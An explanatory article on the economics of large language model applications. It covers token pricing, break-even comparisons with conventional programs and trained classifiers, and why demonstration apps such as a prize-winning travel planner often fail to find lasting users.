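# Which applications of large language models find a market, and why many sample apps do not

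## What a language model application is and what makes a use marketable

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions in response to an input. An LLM application uses such a model for a particular task, such as drafting letters, answering customers or finding faults in code. Developers have built many of these applications since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but most have found few users. Many are sample apps, which are small applications that show what a model can do. Developers build them for tutorials, launches or contests such as hackathons, where a sponsor offers prizes for applications that use its technology. Far fewer applications have become products that people keep and pay for.

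### How an application uses a model

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the reply is complete. Since the pick usually involves chance, the same input can lead to different outputs. Conventional software, whose rules a programmer writes in advance, gives the same output for the same input. The technology analyst Benedict Evans described the practical consequence in his April 2024 essay *Looking for AI use-cases*. He argued that models had become very good at making things that look right, which is enough for some tasks, but that in others something can look right and be wrong.

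An application uses the model through an API, an interface that lets a developer's program send requests to it. A request contains an access key, the name of a model and a message. The model replies in text, and the developer pays for the reply. The sample code for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the website LLM Reference does this in fewer than ten lines of Python. An application that adds little to the model beyond an interface and a fixed instruction is called a wrapper. For example, a developer might put "summarise this meeting" in front of the user's text and build a web page around it. This can take an afternoon, which is one reason there are so many wrappers.

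A model on its own has limits that matter to the developer. The specification in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, several long books' worth, but the model's knowledge stops at 30 April 2026 and includes nothing about a particular company's customers or contracts. With retrieval, the application supplies this missing information by searching a store of documents and copying the passages it finds into the request. With tool use, the developer lists functions that the model may call, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. When one of them fits, the model outputs a call instead of an answer, and the application runs it and returns the result to the model as further input.

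An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest generally available model, describes engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others. Model makers also build these capabilities into their own general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which compete with every specialised application that calls the same models.

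### What a token costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Makers quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. OpenAI gives the bill for a request as a sum:

cost = (I × p_I + K × p_K + O × p_O) ÷ 1,000,000

Here I is the number of uncached input tokens, K the number of cached input tokens, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the list price per million tokens of that kind.

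Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and kept, and can reuse at lower cost. At 150 words a minute, an hour-long meeting produces a transcript of 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, and a 600-word summary comes to 800 tokens. The table applies the formula, without caching, to autumn 2026 list prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, another OpenAI price list covering its small model Luna, and Anthropic's two pages.

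| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One meeting summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra; Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.128 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.064 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol; Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.016 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0016 |

Reasoning and tool use can raise the actual bill. Many models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning effort can use more tokens, even though the price per token stays the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand web searches, and the retrieved text also counts as input. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF.

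Agents affect the cost more than any single tool does, because the application has to resend the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent takes 100 steps. The new material comes to 200,000 tokens, but the repeated history adds up to 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99), or 9.9 million. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, that history costs $19.80 at the full input price and $0.99 at the cached price. Repeated history makes up 98% of the tokens in this example, in line with the 96 to 99% that the data scientist Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports for coding agents.

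Prices have also fallen very fast. In Woolf's timeline, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June 2026 at $1 for input and $6 for output, cut both prices by 80% on 30 July, and released its successor on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50. The input price thus fell by 90% in under three months. Woolf attributes much of the pressure on prices to how easily developers can swap one model for another. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites competition from cheaper Chinese models, and reports that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price.

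### Three conditions for a marketable use

A use is marketable if it beats the next-best alternative by more than it costs, if people return to it, and if someone will pay for it. The next-best alternative is whatever the user would do without the application: fill in a form, run a search, open a general assistant, ask a person, or do nothing. With V for the value of a result to the user and C for everything the user gives up to get it, the comparison reads:

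V(app) − C(app) > V(alternative) − C(alternative)

C(app) includes the price, the effort of using the application, and the time and money needed to check whether the model's output is right. Checking is often the largest of the three, and developers tend to forget it.

Suppose an application summarises a team's weekly meeting, and a reliable record of that meeting is worth $20 to the team. A team member whose time costs $1 a minute spends five minutes reading and correcting the summary. The application therefore leaves the team $15 better off before the developer charges anything. How much of that $15 the developer can charge depends on the team's alternatives.

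| Next-best alternative | V | C | V − C | Most the app can charge per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record at all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $15 |
| A colleague spends 15 minutes writing up notes, and knows which remarks mattered | $22 | $15 | $7 | $8 |
| Someone pastes the call's transcript into a general assistant the team already has (2 minutes, plus 5 to check) | $20 | $7 | $13 | $2 |
| The video-call software includes a summary at no extra charge (5 minutes to check) | $20 | $5 | $15 | $0 |

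The developer spends about $1.05 a meeting, of which three cents is for the summary on GPT-6.2 Sol and $1.02 is for an hour of live transcription at OpenAI's rate of $0.017 a minute. The same application, with the same quality of output, therefore earns a comfortable margin if the customer's alternative is a colleague with a notepad, earns about 95 cents a meeting if it is a general assistant, and loses money on every meeting if it is a free feature of the call software. Cheaper tokens would hardly help, because an 80% cut in the model's price would save the developer less than three cents a meeting and would also lower the rival assistant's costs.

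Raising V(app) does help. According to Evans, the extra value can come from a purpose-built interface that includes what its maker already knows about a problem, whereas a user facing an empty prompt has to think of all of it every time. If the summariser recognises the participants, carries over last week's open tasks and files the new ones where the team keeps them, the record might be worth $26 instead of $20. The developer could then charge up to $6 even when competing with the free feature. The checking cost can cancel this gain. If a board meeting's minutes have legal force, someone may have to listen to the whole recording again, which costs $60 at the same hourly rate and makes using the application worse than having no record at all.

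An application can pass this test once and still fail as a business, because a person who finds it useful only once brings in one sale at most. Retention, the share of users who are still active a given time after they started, measures whether people come back. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (May 2025), Evans applies a demanding standard from social media, asking whether ChatGPT is really working for someone who opens it only once a week. That standard suits a product meant to be part of daily life, but a tax application used once a year may be doing well, so retention must be judged against how often the task comes up. Weekly meetings give an application regular opportunities for use. The usage data are covered in "Which uses have lasted and how that is measured".

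People may use an application without being willing to pay for it. According to Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, of whom 5% paid. The rest evidently get something from it, since they keep using it, but they can easily switch to free rivals. Someone other than the user can also pay. Evans interprets OpenAI's move into advertising as partly a way to cover the cost of serving users who don't pay, and in many offices the employer pays.

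According to Evans in *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), people improvise with email and spreadsheets until many of them are doing a task the same way all the time, with revenue and risk attached to it. The company then buys dedicated software because it needs audit, security and someone accountable. A firm that hires ten graduates a year can manage with a shared folder, but the accounting firm PwC, which hires three to four thousand in his example, needs dedicated software.

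### Why uses have to be searched for

None of this shows a developer where to look, because a general-purpose technology, one that could serve almost any trade, doesn't come with a list of uses. Evans gives an example from the early days of the personal computer. Dan Bricklin watched a professor work through a spreadsheet in chalk on a blackboard, realised that software could do the same, and made VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program. Accountants who saw it found that they could do a week's work in an afternoon, and they paid about $12,000 in today's money for a computer to run it. A lawyer or a graphic designer might have admired the same demonstration but had no use for the program, and software for their work came later.

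Evans had by then tried chatbots for eighteen months and found nothing that fitted his own work. One obstacle was that the models were not yet good enough at many tasks, and might or might not become so. The deeper obstacle would remain however good they became, because someone still has to notice that a piece of work is a separate task a model could do, build a tool for it, and persuade people to use it. He argued that most of what software automates is work people do not recognise as a task until someone points it out.

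Evans set this against a view then common in the technology industry, that a single general model would do any task on request, so nobody would need to write separate applications. The search for uses would then more or less end with the general assistant. If Evans is right, LLMs are more like SQL, the database language used inside many business products. They are a component that makes many new products possible, but people still have to think of those products.

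The makers of the models are poorly placed to work out what they are for, because they do not know their users' work. OpenAI recalls in *AI for self empowerment* (2026) being "shocked" by the creative ways in which people applied ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, its head of product, says in a remark quoted by Evans that after months of work a researcher messages her with something new and asks how she is going to use it. Users know their own work but not what the models can do for it. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist, wrote in March 2025 about a student stuck on an obscure software library and a scholar of Aramaic texts, neither of whom had realised that an LLM could help. A lawyer he spoke to alternated between believing that LLMs could do almost anything in law and believing that nobody could trust them with any of it.

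Much has changed since Evans's first essay, and most of the changes affect the obstacle he considered less important. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, compared with 17.9% for the version it released in September. Tokens cost a fraction of what they did in the spring. Models now write code well enough that people who can't program can have a small tool made in minutes. When Evans returned to the subject in September 2026, he observed that a tool to automate a ten-minute task, which might once have taken an hour to build, now takes five minutes.

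He nonetheless held to his main point, that a good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, and that cheap code does not make that lawyer wonder what better software would look like. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* (January 2026) acknowledges a widening gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, which Evans's argument would predict. OpenAI urges people and companies to make fuller use of the tools they have, while Evans suspects that a chatbot is the wrong product for many tasks. The gap alone doesn't show which side is right, since slow habits and missing products would both produce it.

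Companies have begun to pay directly for the search for uses. They bring in "forward-deployed engineers", people who know what a model can do and who walk around a law firm or an architect's office looking for work that the staff no longer notice. They also run pilots, and Evans estimates that about half work. He considers that normal, but a company with hundreds of workflows and five or ten pilots is searching very slowly. He also recalls that many successful software companies came after half a dozen earlier attempts that picked the wrong problem or the wrong approach. Given that record, one would expect a high failure rate among LLM applications even if the technology has a great many uses still to be found.

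## When conventional software does the job better

For many tasks, the next-best alternative to an LLM application is an ordinary program. A booking form or a unit converter costs almost nothing to run, and users rarely need to check its output. An LLM application that competes with it therefore has a higher C and often no higher V. Matt Pocock, in *What Can You Use LLM's For?*, gives developers a rule of thumb: "if it can be built deterministically, it should be." The rule is a sensible default, but it leaves out the cost of development, and many programs that a developer could write would not be worth the work.

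### Five questions to ask about a task

A developer can decide most cases by asking these questions in turn.

1. Are the inputs structured? A date picked from a calendar or a row in a spreadsheet is structured, because the developer knows in advance what each part means. An email isn't. Sometimes the input is messy only because nobody gave the user a form, and then a form is the cheapest solution.
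2. Can someone write the rule down? A discount for orders over $100 takes one line of code. Nobody can write out a complete rule for recognising an angry email, but people can collect examples of angry emails. A developer can use such examples to train a classifier, a small model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories.
3. Must the output be identical every time? Payroll and tax calculations have to be, because an auditor may repeat them. An LLM server can also give repeatable output, but at a price. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 24 to 36% loss of throughput when SGLang, a program for serving models, ran in its deterministic mode. Repeatable output can still be wrong, in which case it is wrong every time.
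4. What does an error cost? This includes the cost of finding the error. A poor film recommendation costs nothing, while a payment to the wrong supplier may take weeks to recover.
5. How many times will the task run? A program has to repay the cost of writing it, and a task that comes up twice a year may never do so.

The table applies these questions to five tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Can someone write the rule? | Identical output? | An error means | Runs | Choice |
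|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | A number and two units | Yes | Required | Anything up to a ruined machine part | Very many | Program |
| Booking a table | Place, date, time, party size | Yes | Required | A spoiled evening | Many | Program |
| Answering from a fixed list of questions | A menu choice or free text | Yes for the answers, partly for the matching | Required | A customer with the wrong information | Many | Stored answers, with a menu or rules to select one |
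| Sorting support emails | Free text | No, but past emails supply examples | Useful | Delay and double handling | Many | Trained classifier, or an LLM if there are few examples |
| Extracting fields from varied invoices | Documents in hundreds of layouts | Only for one layout at a time | Useful | A wrong payment | Many | LLM to read, program to check |

Unit conversion is settled by the first two questions. A mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres, and every phone already has a converter.

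Booking a table looks more like work for an assistant, because people say things like "somewhere quiet near the station on Friday". A model can help them choose. Once they have chosen, the booking itself consists of a few fields and a button. The remaining difficulty is that some restaurants take bookings only through their own websites, which an agent would have to operate. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) compares two ways of automating web tasks of this kind. If a model examines the page at every step, the bill is:

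cost = M × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) × C_t

Here M is the number of times the task runs, N the number of steps in each run, S the size of the page in tokens at each step, and C_t the price of a token. Suppose a booking takes ten steps and each page is 5,000 tokens. At GPT-6.2 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, the agent costs 10 cents per booking, or $100 per thousand, and each extra step adds another chance of error. In the alternative design, the model reads the page once and writes a script that handles every later run without the model, though somebody has to replace the script when the restaurant redesigns its site.

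### How many runs justify a program

The questions about error cost and volume can be combined in a formula. Let F be the cost of writing the program, and take its running cost and its errors as zero. The model costs c per task. It also makes an error with probability p, and each error loses L, so on average a task costs c + pL. After N tasks the program has cost F and the model N × (c + pL). The two are equal at the break-even volume:

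N* = F ÷ (c + pL)

Suppose a programmer charges $2,000 for the program, while the model costs $0.002 per task and is wrong 1% of the time, and each error costs $5. Then the model's expected cost per task, c + pL, is $0.052, and the break-even point, N*, is about 38,500 tasks. A business with 100 tasks a day would need more than a year to recover the cost of the program, and might reasonably choose the model.

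Now suppose a coding agent writes the same program for $50, including the time of the person who describes and tests it. N* falls to about 960 tasks, which the same business reaches in ten days. Cheaper code generation moves repetitive tasks from the model to ordinary programs. Better models can therefore reduce demand for LLM applications, because a customer can buy one program instead of paying for a model's answer each time the task runs.

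Errors account for 5 of the 5.2 cents in this example, so comparing only token prices misses most of the cost. Free tokens would raise the break-even volume for the $2,000 program only from 38,500 to 40,000, while cutting the model's error rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 286,000.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, use a version of this formula that counts tokens but not errors. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 400 tasks that each required choosing the right software function and filling in its parameters. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 per request, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 runs. The program answered in 4.5 milliseconds, while the model took two seconds. The generated program gave wrong results for 16 of the 400 tasks, and an automatic check caught these before anyone used them. The 17-run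 figure excludes the work of specifying the task, which would make up most of a realistic $50 cost.

Assuming prices of $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens, the paper also estimates that a million runs a month would cost $22,000 with the model and $555 with the program. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 and $20, the costs would be about $6,200 and $515, so the model would still be twelve times as expensive. Five of the authors work at XY.AI Labs, which has an interest in the approach.

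The formula's weakest assumption is that the program makes no errors. If it has an error rate q, the denominator becomes c + (p − q)L, and a program that errs much more often than the model never breaks even, however little it cost to write. For example, Trooskens and colleagues ran a program based on regular expressions, patterns that match text by its form, on 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans, from hundreds of vendors. It got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for the model. It did worst on currency amounts and customer names, getting around 10% of them right.

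### How LLMs compare with trained classifiers

A trained classifier, the middle option between a written rule and an LLM, suits tasks where people can label examples but can't state the rule. The usual choice is a model from the BERT family, a group of small language models that a developer can train further and run on an ordinary server. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three of these models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tests. The small models were trained on labelled examples, whereas the LLMs received instructions and at most a few examples. The scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Costs are per million requests.

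| Test | Labelled examples used in training | Best trained classifier | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 94.8, $33 | 96.5, $2,120 |
| Short review phrases (SST-2) | 47,144 | 94.4, $8 | 94.4, $600 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 94.6, $10 | 91.4, $441 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | 560,000 | 99.4, $7 | 98.8, $752 |

The classifiers were far cheaper than the language models, and they were more accurate on news topics and encyclopedia entries. The difference in speed was smaller. The classifiers typically responded in 98 to 622 milliseconds, GPT-4o in 326 to 417, and Claude in 1,003 to 1,435. GPT-4o was faster than two of the three classifiers on film reviews, which are long.

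The cost gap in this study matters less than it appears to. A company that sorts 1,000 emails a day would pay about $160 a year at Claude's rate for news topics, and about $4 with a classifier. The saving wouldn't cover the cost of labelling the classifier's training examples. Prices have also changed since Valdes Gonzalez recorded them in January 2026. GPT-4o's instructions for news topics took 106 tokens, and its output took one. A million requests of that size would cost about $11 on GPT-6 Luna, about the same as with the classifiers, provided that the model answers without reasoning first. Accuracy is worth much more than the saving. Three extra mistakes per hundred emails, at $5 each, would cost the same company about $55,000 a year.

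Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, compared a trained classifier with LLMs on IT help desk requests, which are similar to the support emails in the table. The dataset had 47,837 requests in eight categories. On a test sample, the classifier got 87.9% right and the best LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 47.7% right. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had been trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The LLMs were all small, and were given at most 24 examples and no definition of categories such as "Miscellaneous". A new employee with the same instructions would also have struggled. The result shows how much of a company's sorting rule may exist only in its past decisions.

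Gupta also calculates when software should hand a ticket to a person. If a correct route costs nothing, a human sorter costs 1 and a wrong route costs 5, automatic routing costs no more than a human only if the chance of being right is at least 80%, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Applying this rule requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies produced useful scores. Sending its low-scoring tickets to a human cut the average cost from 0.76 to 0.47, and the classifier still routed 70.5% of tickets, with 95% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, gave every ticket the maximum confidence score and was right on 46%. After Gupta corrected the scores for this overconfidence, seven of the eight LLM set-ups sent every ticket to a human.

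The widest comparison tested a typed decision model, a newer kind of model that takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, without any training by the developer. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) substituted one such model, Jev, for the methods in 24 published papers. Jev cost a median of five cents per 1,000 items and matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 tests. It did so on only 4 of the 38 tests where the published method had trained on the task's own labels. Jev performed well when choosing between two plain options and badly when there were hundreds.

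Šuppa and Kopčan trace most of Jev's failures to labelling conventions that a category's name doesn't reveal. In one set of social media posts, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, whereas the annotators had applied it to 150. Part of the remedy is to write the convention into the question Jev is given, which relates to the second of the five questions. With 500 labelled examples, improved questions and calibration closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published methods. Small classifiers trained on the same examples closed 59%, and an open LLM with further training closed 97%. The advantage of small classifiers in Valdes Gonzalez's study thus depends partly on having tens of thousands of labels.

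Some tasks have structured inputs but no known rule for getting the answer. A company may have a table of its customers, for example, but no rule that determines which of them will leave. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) collected tests by 126 students on 18 business tables. Standard statistical models, trained on no more labels than the tables already contained, beat the best LLM set-up in 86% of cases. In the cases where the tests showed when the statistical models overtook the LLM, they needed a median of about 6% of the training data. Ding recommends collecting a few hundred labels and training a statistical model. The main comparison covered only two small LLMs, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current models.

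### Dividing the work between a model and a program

Many tasks have one step that conventional software handles poorly, and a developer can use an LLM for that step alone. For example, a company may have a fixed list of customer questions with answers already written. If the list is short, customers can pick their question from a menu, and no model is needed. If customers type questions in their own words, an LLM can match each one to an entry on the list, and conventional software can then display the stored answer word for word.

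Even the matching may not need a model each time. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), an LLM wrote rules that an ordinary program then applied. On 200 customer queries to a bank, 126 rules covered 62.5% and were right on 97.6% of those. The LLM scored 98% on all 200. A bank could therefore handle about three in five queries with rules and pass the rest to a model or a person.

The same method shows which parts of a text suit rules. In court decisions, rules found dates, quantities and case numbers better than the LLM did, but did worse on people, organisations and places, whose names have no fixed form. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with about 1,500 for the LLM, and writing them took fewer than 20 model calls and about 12 minutes. People can also read and correct the rules. One rule had mistaken case numbers such as 1432/03 for quantities. A round of repair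 based on three sentences of feedback, including one about this mistake, raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. The results come from single runs, and repeated runs varied by about three points.

With invoices, by contrast, the model does most of the reading. Trooskens and colleagues built a version in which a program controls the sequence of steps and calls the LLM only to extract fields in a set format. This version scored the same as the LLM alone on key fields (80.0%), but it scored higher on individual invoice lines (80.4% compared with 74.5%) and was more than twice as fast. Because a fifth of the key fields were still wrong, a company would have to check the results before paying. A program can easily do part of that checking, for example by adding up the lines and comparing the sum with the stated total.

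In an example from the same paper, an insurer decides whether to cover a diabetes drug. The model extracts four facts from the patient's notes, including a blood-sugar value and whether the patient has type 2 diabetes. A program sends implausible blood-sugar values to a human reviewer and then applies the insurer's rules. An auditor can trace the decision to a line of code. The program would still miss a plausible misreading by the model, such as a diagnosis the patient doesn't have.

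Applicants can also check the model's output. *Notes on how to use LLMs in your product* describes a mortgage application in which people normally type in their figures and then upload documents to prove them. In the revised version, they upload the documents first, a model extracts the figures, and they correct any mistakes. Staff review the corrections and any risks that fixed rules have flagged. Applicants type less, and they check the figures first because they know them best.

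Another hybrid uses a classifier for the easy cases and an LLM for the rest. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used a classifier to sort survey responses by topic and sent only those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of using the LLM for every response. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and at current prices the saving would often be too small to justify maintaining two systems.

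### When the model is still the better choice

The formula also favors using the model in many cases. At the same 5.2 cents per task, 100 tasks cost $5.20, so even a $50 program would cost more than it saved. Pocock gives the example of a friend who studies hawk migration from handwritten nineteenth-century records. A model can turn the old logs into a table, and nobody will need software for that job again.

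The same applies to a task that keeps changing, because each change adds part of F again. If a company handles 500 cases a month and has to rewrite a $50 program every month, it never reaches 960 cases before the next rewrite. With an LLM, someone edits the instructions instead. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this let a whole research team, including people with no machine learning experience, help improve a classifier. The team still needed labelled test data to measure the model's accuracy, which used up some of the time saved.

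A trained classifier can lose accuracy when its inputs change, even if the task stays the same. An earlier classifier for Spanish electricity bills had a precision of 91.86% on layouts from its training data and 67.20% on new ones. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a few sample bills and tested it on layouts that weren't among the samples. It reached an F1 score of 97.61%. The two measures differ and the bills were synthetic, but a fall of almost 25 points is a serious problem for any company that takes on new suppliers. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) found the same weakness in a trained BERT classifier, which did well on its test set but fell behind Llama 3.1 70B, a model not trained for the task, on a company's own data.

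Newer models also make fewer errors. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested how well models detect anxiety in social media posts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 without training on the task, ahead of the best BERT-type classifier at 0.831. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806, so whether an LLM beat the classifier depended on which LLM the researchers chose. An earlier study of the same posts had reported 0.740 for the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B without training on the task and 0.860 with it. Models without this training have come close to the best trained result but haven't passed it.

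Trooskens and colleagues estimate that LLM prices fall roughly tenfold a year. If the model's price and its error rate both fell tenfold, the $50 program would need about 9,600 runs to break even instead of 960. That would still be only a quarter of the original 38,500, because the coding agent in the earlier example had cut the cost of the program fortyfold. At 100 tasks a day, the business would recover its $50 in a little over three months.

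## Why demonstration chatbots look more useful than they are

A typical sample app is a wrapper, so it competes with general assistants as well as conventional software. The assistants take the same requests directly, often for free, so a specialised chatbot needs something they lack. It may hold private data, such as a company's contracts, or be able to take actions, such as making a booking. It may also be part of people's existing workflow, which saves them copying text in and out. Many sample apps have none of these advantages.

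### Four common sample apps

| Sample app | What it adds to a general assistant | What it adds to a form or search page | What would make it worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a PDF | Nothing, for a single document | Answers that a keyword search misses | Private data, such as a firm's whole archive |
| Recipe maker | Nothing | A recipe for exactly what is in the fridge, though nobody has cooked it | The power to order missing ingredients |
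| Travel planner | Live prices, if the developer has access to them | A plan instead of a list of results | The power to book, and to rebook when an airline cancels |
| Persona bot | A saved instruction | Conversation | A memory of earlier conversations |

Apps for chatting with a PDF once did something that ChatGPT couldn't. Early models could read only a few pages at a time, so developers had to build retrieval. Now GPT-6 Astra accepts several long books in one request. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) added a test of reasoning across 4,592 PDF pages to its standard index of general models.

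The chat interface can also be a drawback. In *5 Patterns for using LLMs without creating a chatbot*, Gunnar Grimnes objects that typing is slow, that an empty text box doesn't show users what the app can do, and that users have to copy and paste between the chat and the rest of their work. He prefers to have the model read text in the background. For example, the shipping technology company Metizoft has to identify which of tens of thousands of purchase order lines a day may involve hazardous material. Grimnes's team used a model to process 80% of the lines automatically, and people handle the difficult ones that remain.

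The user of a recipe maker can fully check a recipe only by cooking it, whereas a recipe website has comments from people who have already cooked the dish. A persona bot, which answers in the voice of Socrates or a pirate, is the simplest kind of wrapper, since anyone can type the same instruction into ChatGPT. But its answers need almost no checking, because a pirate's joke can't be wrong in the way that a visa rule can.

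### Trippy, a prize-winning travel planner

The app Trippy won the award for best use of Firebase, Google's app-building tools, in a 2024 Google developer contest. According to the Cameroonian news site Mimi Mefo Info, its developer, Muluh Godson, heard of the contest a month before the deadline and won $50,000. Firebase's *Trippy* describes the app's features and the outside services behind them.

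| Feature | Source of the content | The traveller's alternative | What Trippy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerary | Gemini | A general assistant | A plan that the rest of the app can use |
| Flights | Amadeus, a travel data company | A flight search site | Results beside the itinerary |
| Local events | Eventbrite, with Gemini matching them to the traveller | Eventbrite's own site | A shorter list |
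| Visa information | Henley Passport Index | A government website | Convenience |
| Expenses | Gemini for reading receipts, Open Exchange Rates for the rates | A spreadsheet | A record in one currency |
| Trip assistant | Gemini, with the current trip in the request | A general assistant | No need to paste in the plan |
| Games | Gemini | Any other game | A way to pass the time |

Trippy takes its flights, exchange rates and visa information from databases, since an invented answer could ruin a trip. That is good design, but it also means a traveller can get the same facts from a search page. A general assistant can also write an itinerary like the one Gemini produces. Trippy's own contribution is to keep everything about one trip in one place, and it could also connect to a service for booking accommodation.

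Suppose this convenience saves 20 minutes per trip compared with using a general assistant and a few websites. At $1 a minute, a person who takes two trips a year gains $40. If finding the app again and entering the details takes ten minutes each time, $20 a year remains. The developer has to pay for the model, the flight data and reaching the customer out of that $20. A travel agent who plans trips every day would gain much more, but would also need the app to work with the agency's booking system.

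The idea was also easy to copy. Google's contest pages for *iTravel*, *DestinAI* and *Trip Lab* describe three more planners that generate itineraries with Gemini. Trip Lab differs a little in that the traveller first chooses between photographs.

In explaining the award, Firebase praised the number of Firebase services and outside APIs that Trippy combines, and added that "it felt like you could use this app–and no other" for an entire trip. The number of services matters to a sponsor that wants to promote them and gave the prize for using them well, but travellers have no reason to care about it. Trippy also seems to have been unreleased when it won. In the forum thread *Best Use of Firebase*, another contestant hoped that the developer, who posts there as Ndahi, would get to release it.

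A travel app that can make bookings can serve a narrower need. eGlobal Travel Media reports on a 2026 contest whose entrants could search live travel inventory and complete real bookings. One winner was a hotel concierge for airline standby passengers, who may learn late in the evening that there is no seat and then need a nearby room more than a list of sights.

### What ChatGPT can generate in place of an app

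General assistants can now produce small interfaces as well as text. In *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (2026), Khamosh Pathak of Android Authority tested a free ChatGPT feature that builds interactive mini apps inside the chat.

| Mini app | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 tracker | Next race, some news, top three drivers | No automatic updates, and the full schedule and standings were on the official website |
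| Bill splitter | Tips, number of people, unequal shares | Nothing |
| Coffee companion | Recipe steps and a visual calculator | The timer never ran, and the tasting journal lasted only for the session |
| Trip planner | A three-day food tour of Goa, refined through questions, with a timetable and a budget | Nothing that Pathak reports |

The trip planner was one of the two successes, which makes an itinerary generator harder to sell. ChatGPT did well at tasks that end with one answer and badly at those that need stored data or fresh information. Conventional software easily supplies both, along with a working timer, so a developer can still offer these things, at least until OpenAI adds them. Pathak tried each idea briefly, soon after the feature appeared, so the failures reflect the state of the feature in October 2026 more than any lasting limit.

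### What a demonstration leaves out

In *LLMs Are the Ultimate Demoware*, the programmer Charlie Meyer, who has built demoware himself, uses the term for software that performs a simulated task well and then fails in daily use. For example, a dashboard looks valuable if the presenter opens it to the data for the one salesperson whose figures form a clear pattern. Building a convincing dashboard used to take time, but language models contain some information about almost every subject, so a developer can now prepare a demonstration for almost any trade with a few prompts.

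Developers can make an unreliable app look reliable by choosing which inputs to show. Suppose an app gives a good answer half the time. A developer who tries five questions has a 97% chance of getting at least one good answer to show, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. The audience sees only that answer, so it can't tell the app from one that works every time.

Even an honestly chosen example would reveal very little. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the standard limit on what a run of successes can establish. After k randomly chosen outputs with no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

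q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

From one flawless answer, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that an app is wrong at most 19 times in 20. Ten flawless answers lower that limit to an error rate of 26%, and it takes 299 to lower it below 1%.

People also see a demonstration only once, so they don't find out whether the same question gets a different answer next week, or whether they would bother to ask it again. Phillip Carter, a product manager quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), said that LLM products are easy to bring to market but hard to keep there. He found that details that had worked well stopped working with real users, and the team had to revise its prompts, its retrieval and sometimes the whole design.

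Errors in a demonstration do no harm. The demonstration of a travel-planning chatbot ends when the itinerary appears on the screen, months before a traveler would discover that a museum on it is closed.

Meyer suggests that buyers ask, "If you took the software away, could you do your job?" This test is too strict, because people could do their jobs without a bill splitter or a spelling checker, yet both are worth having if they beat the alternative. Meyer also rejected the argument that better models would turn demoware into good software after the sale, because he thought models had stopped improving quickly, but the jump in Claude's Remote Labor Index score shows that they hadn't. A buyer can reasonably expect some of today's failures to disappear, though the general assistant will improve too.

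### How errors compound over many steps

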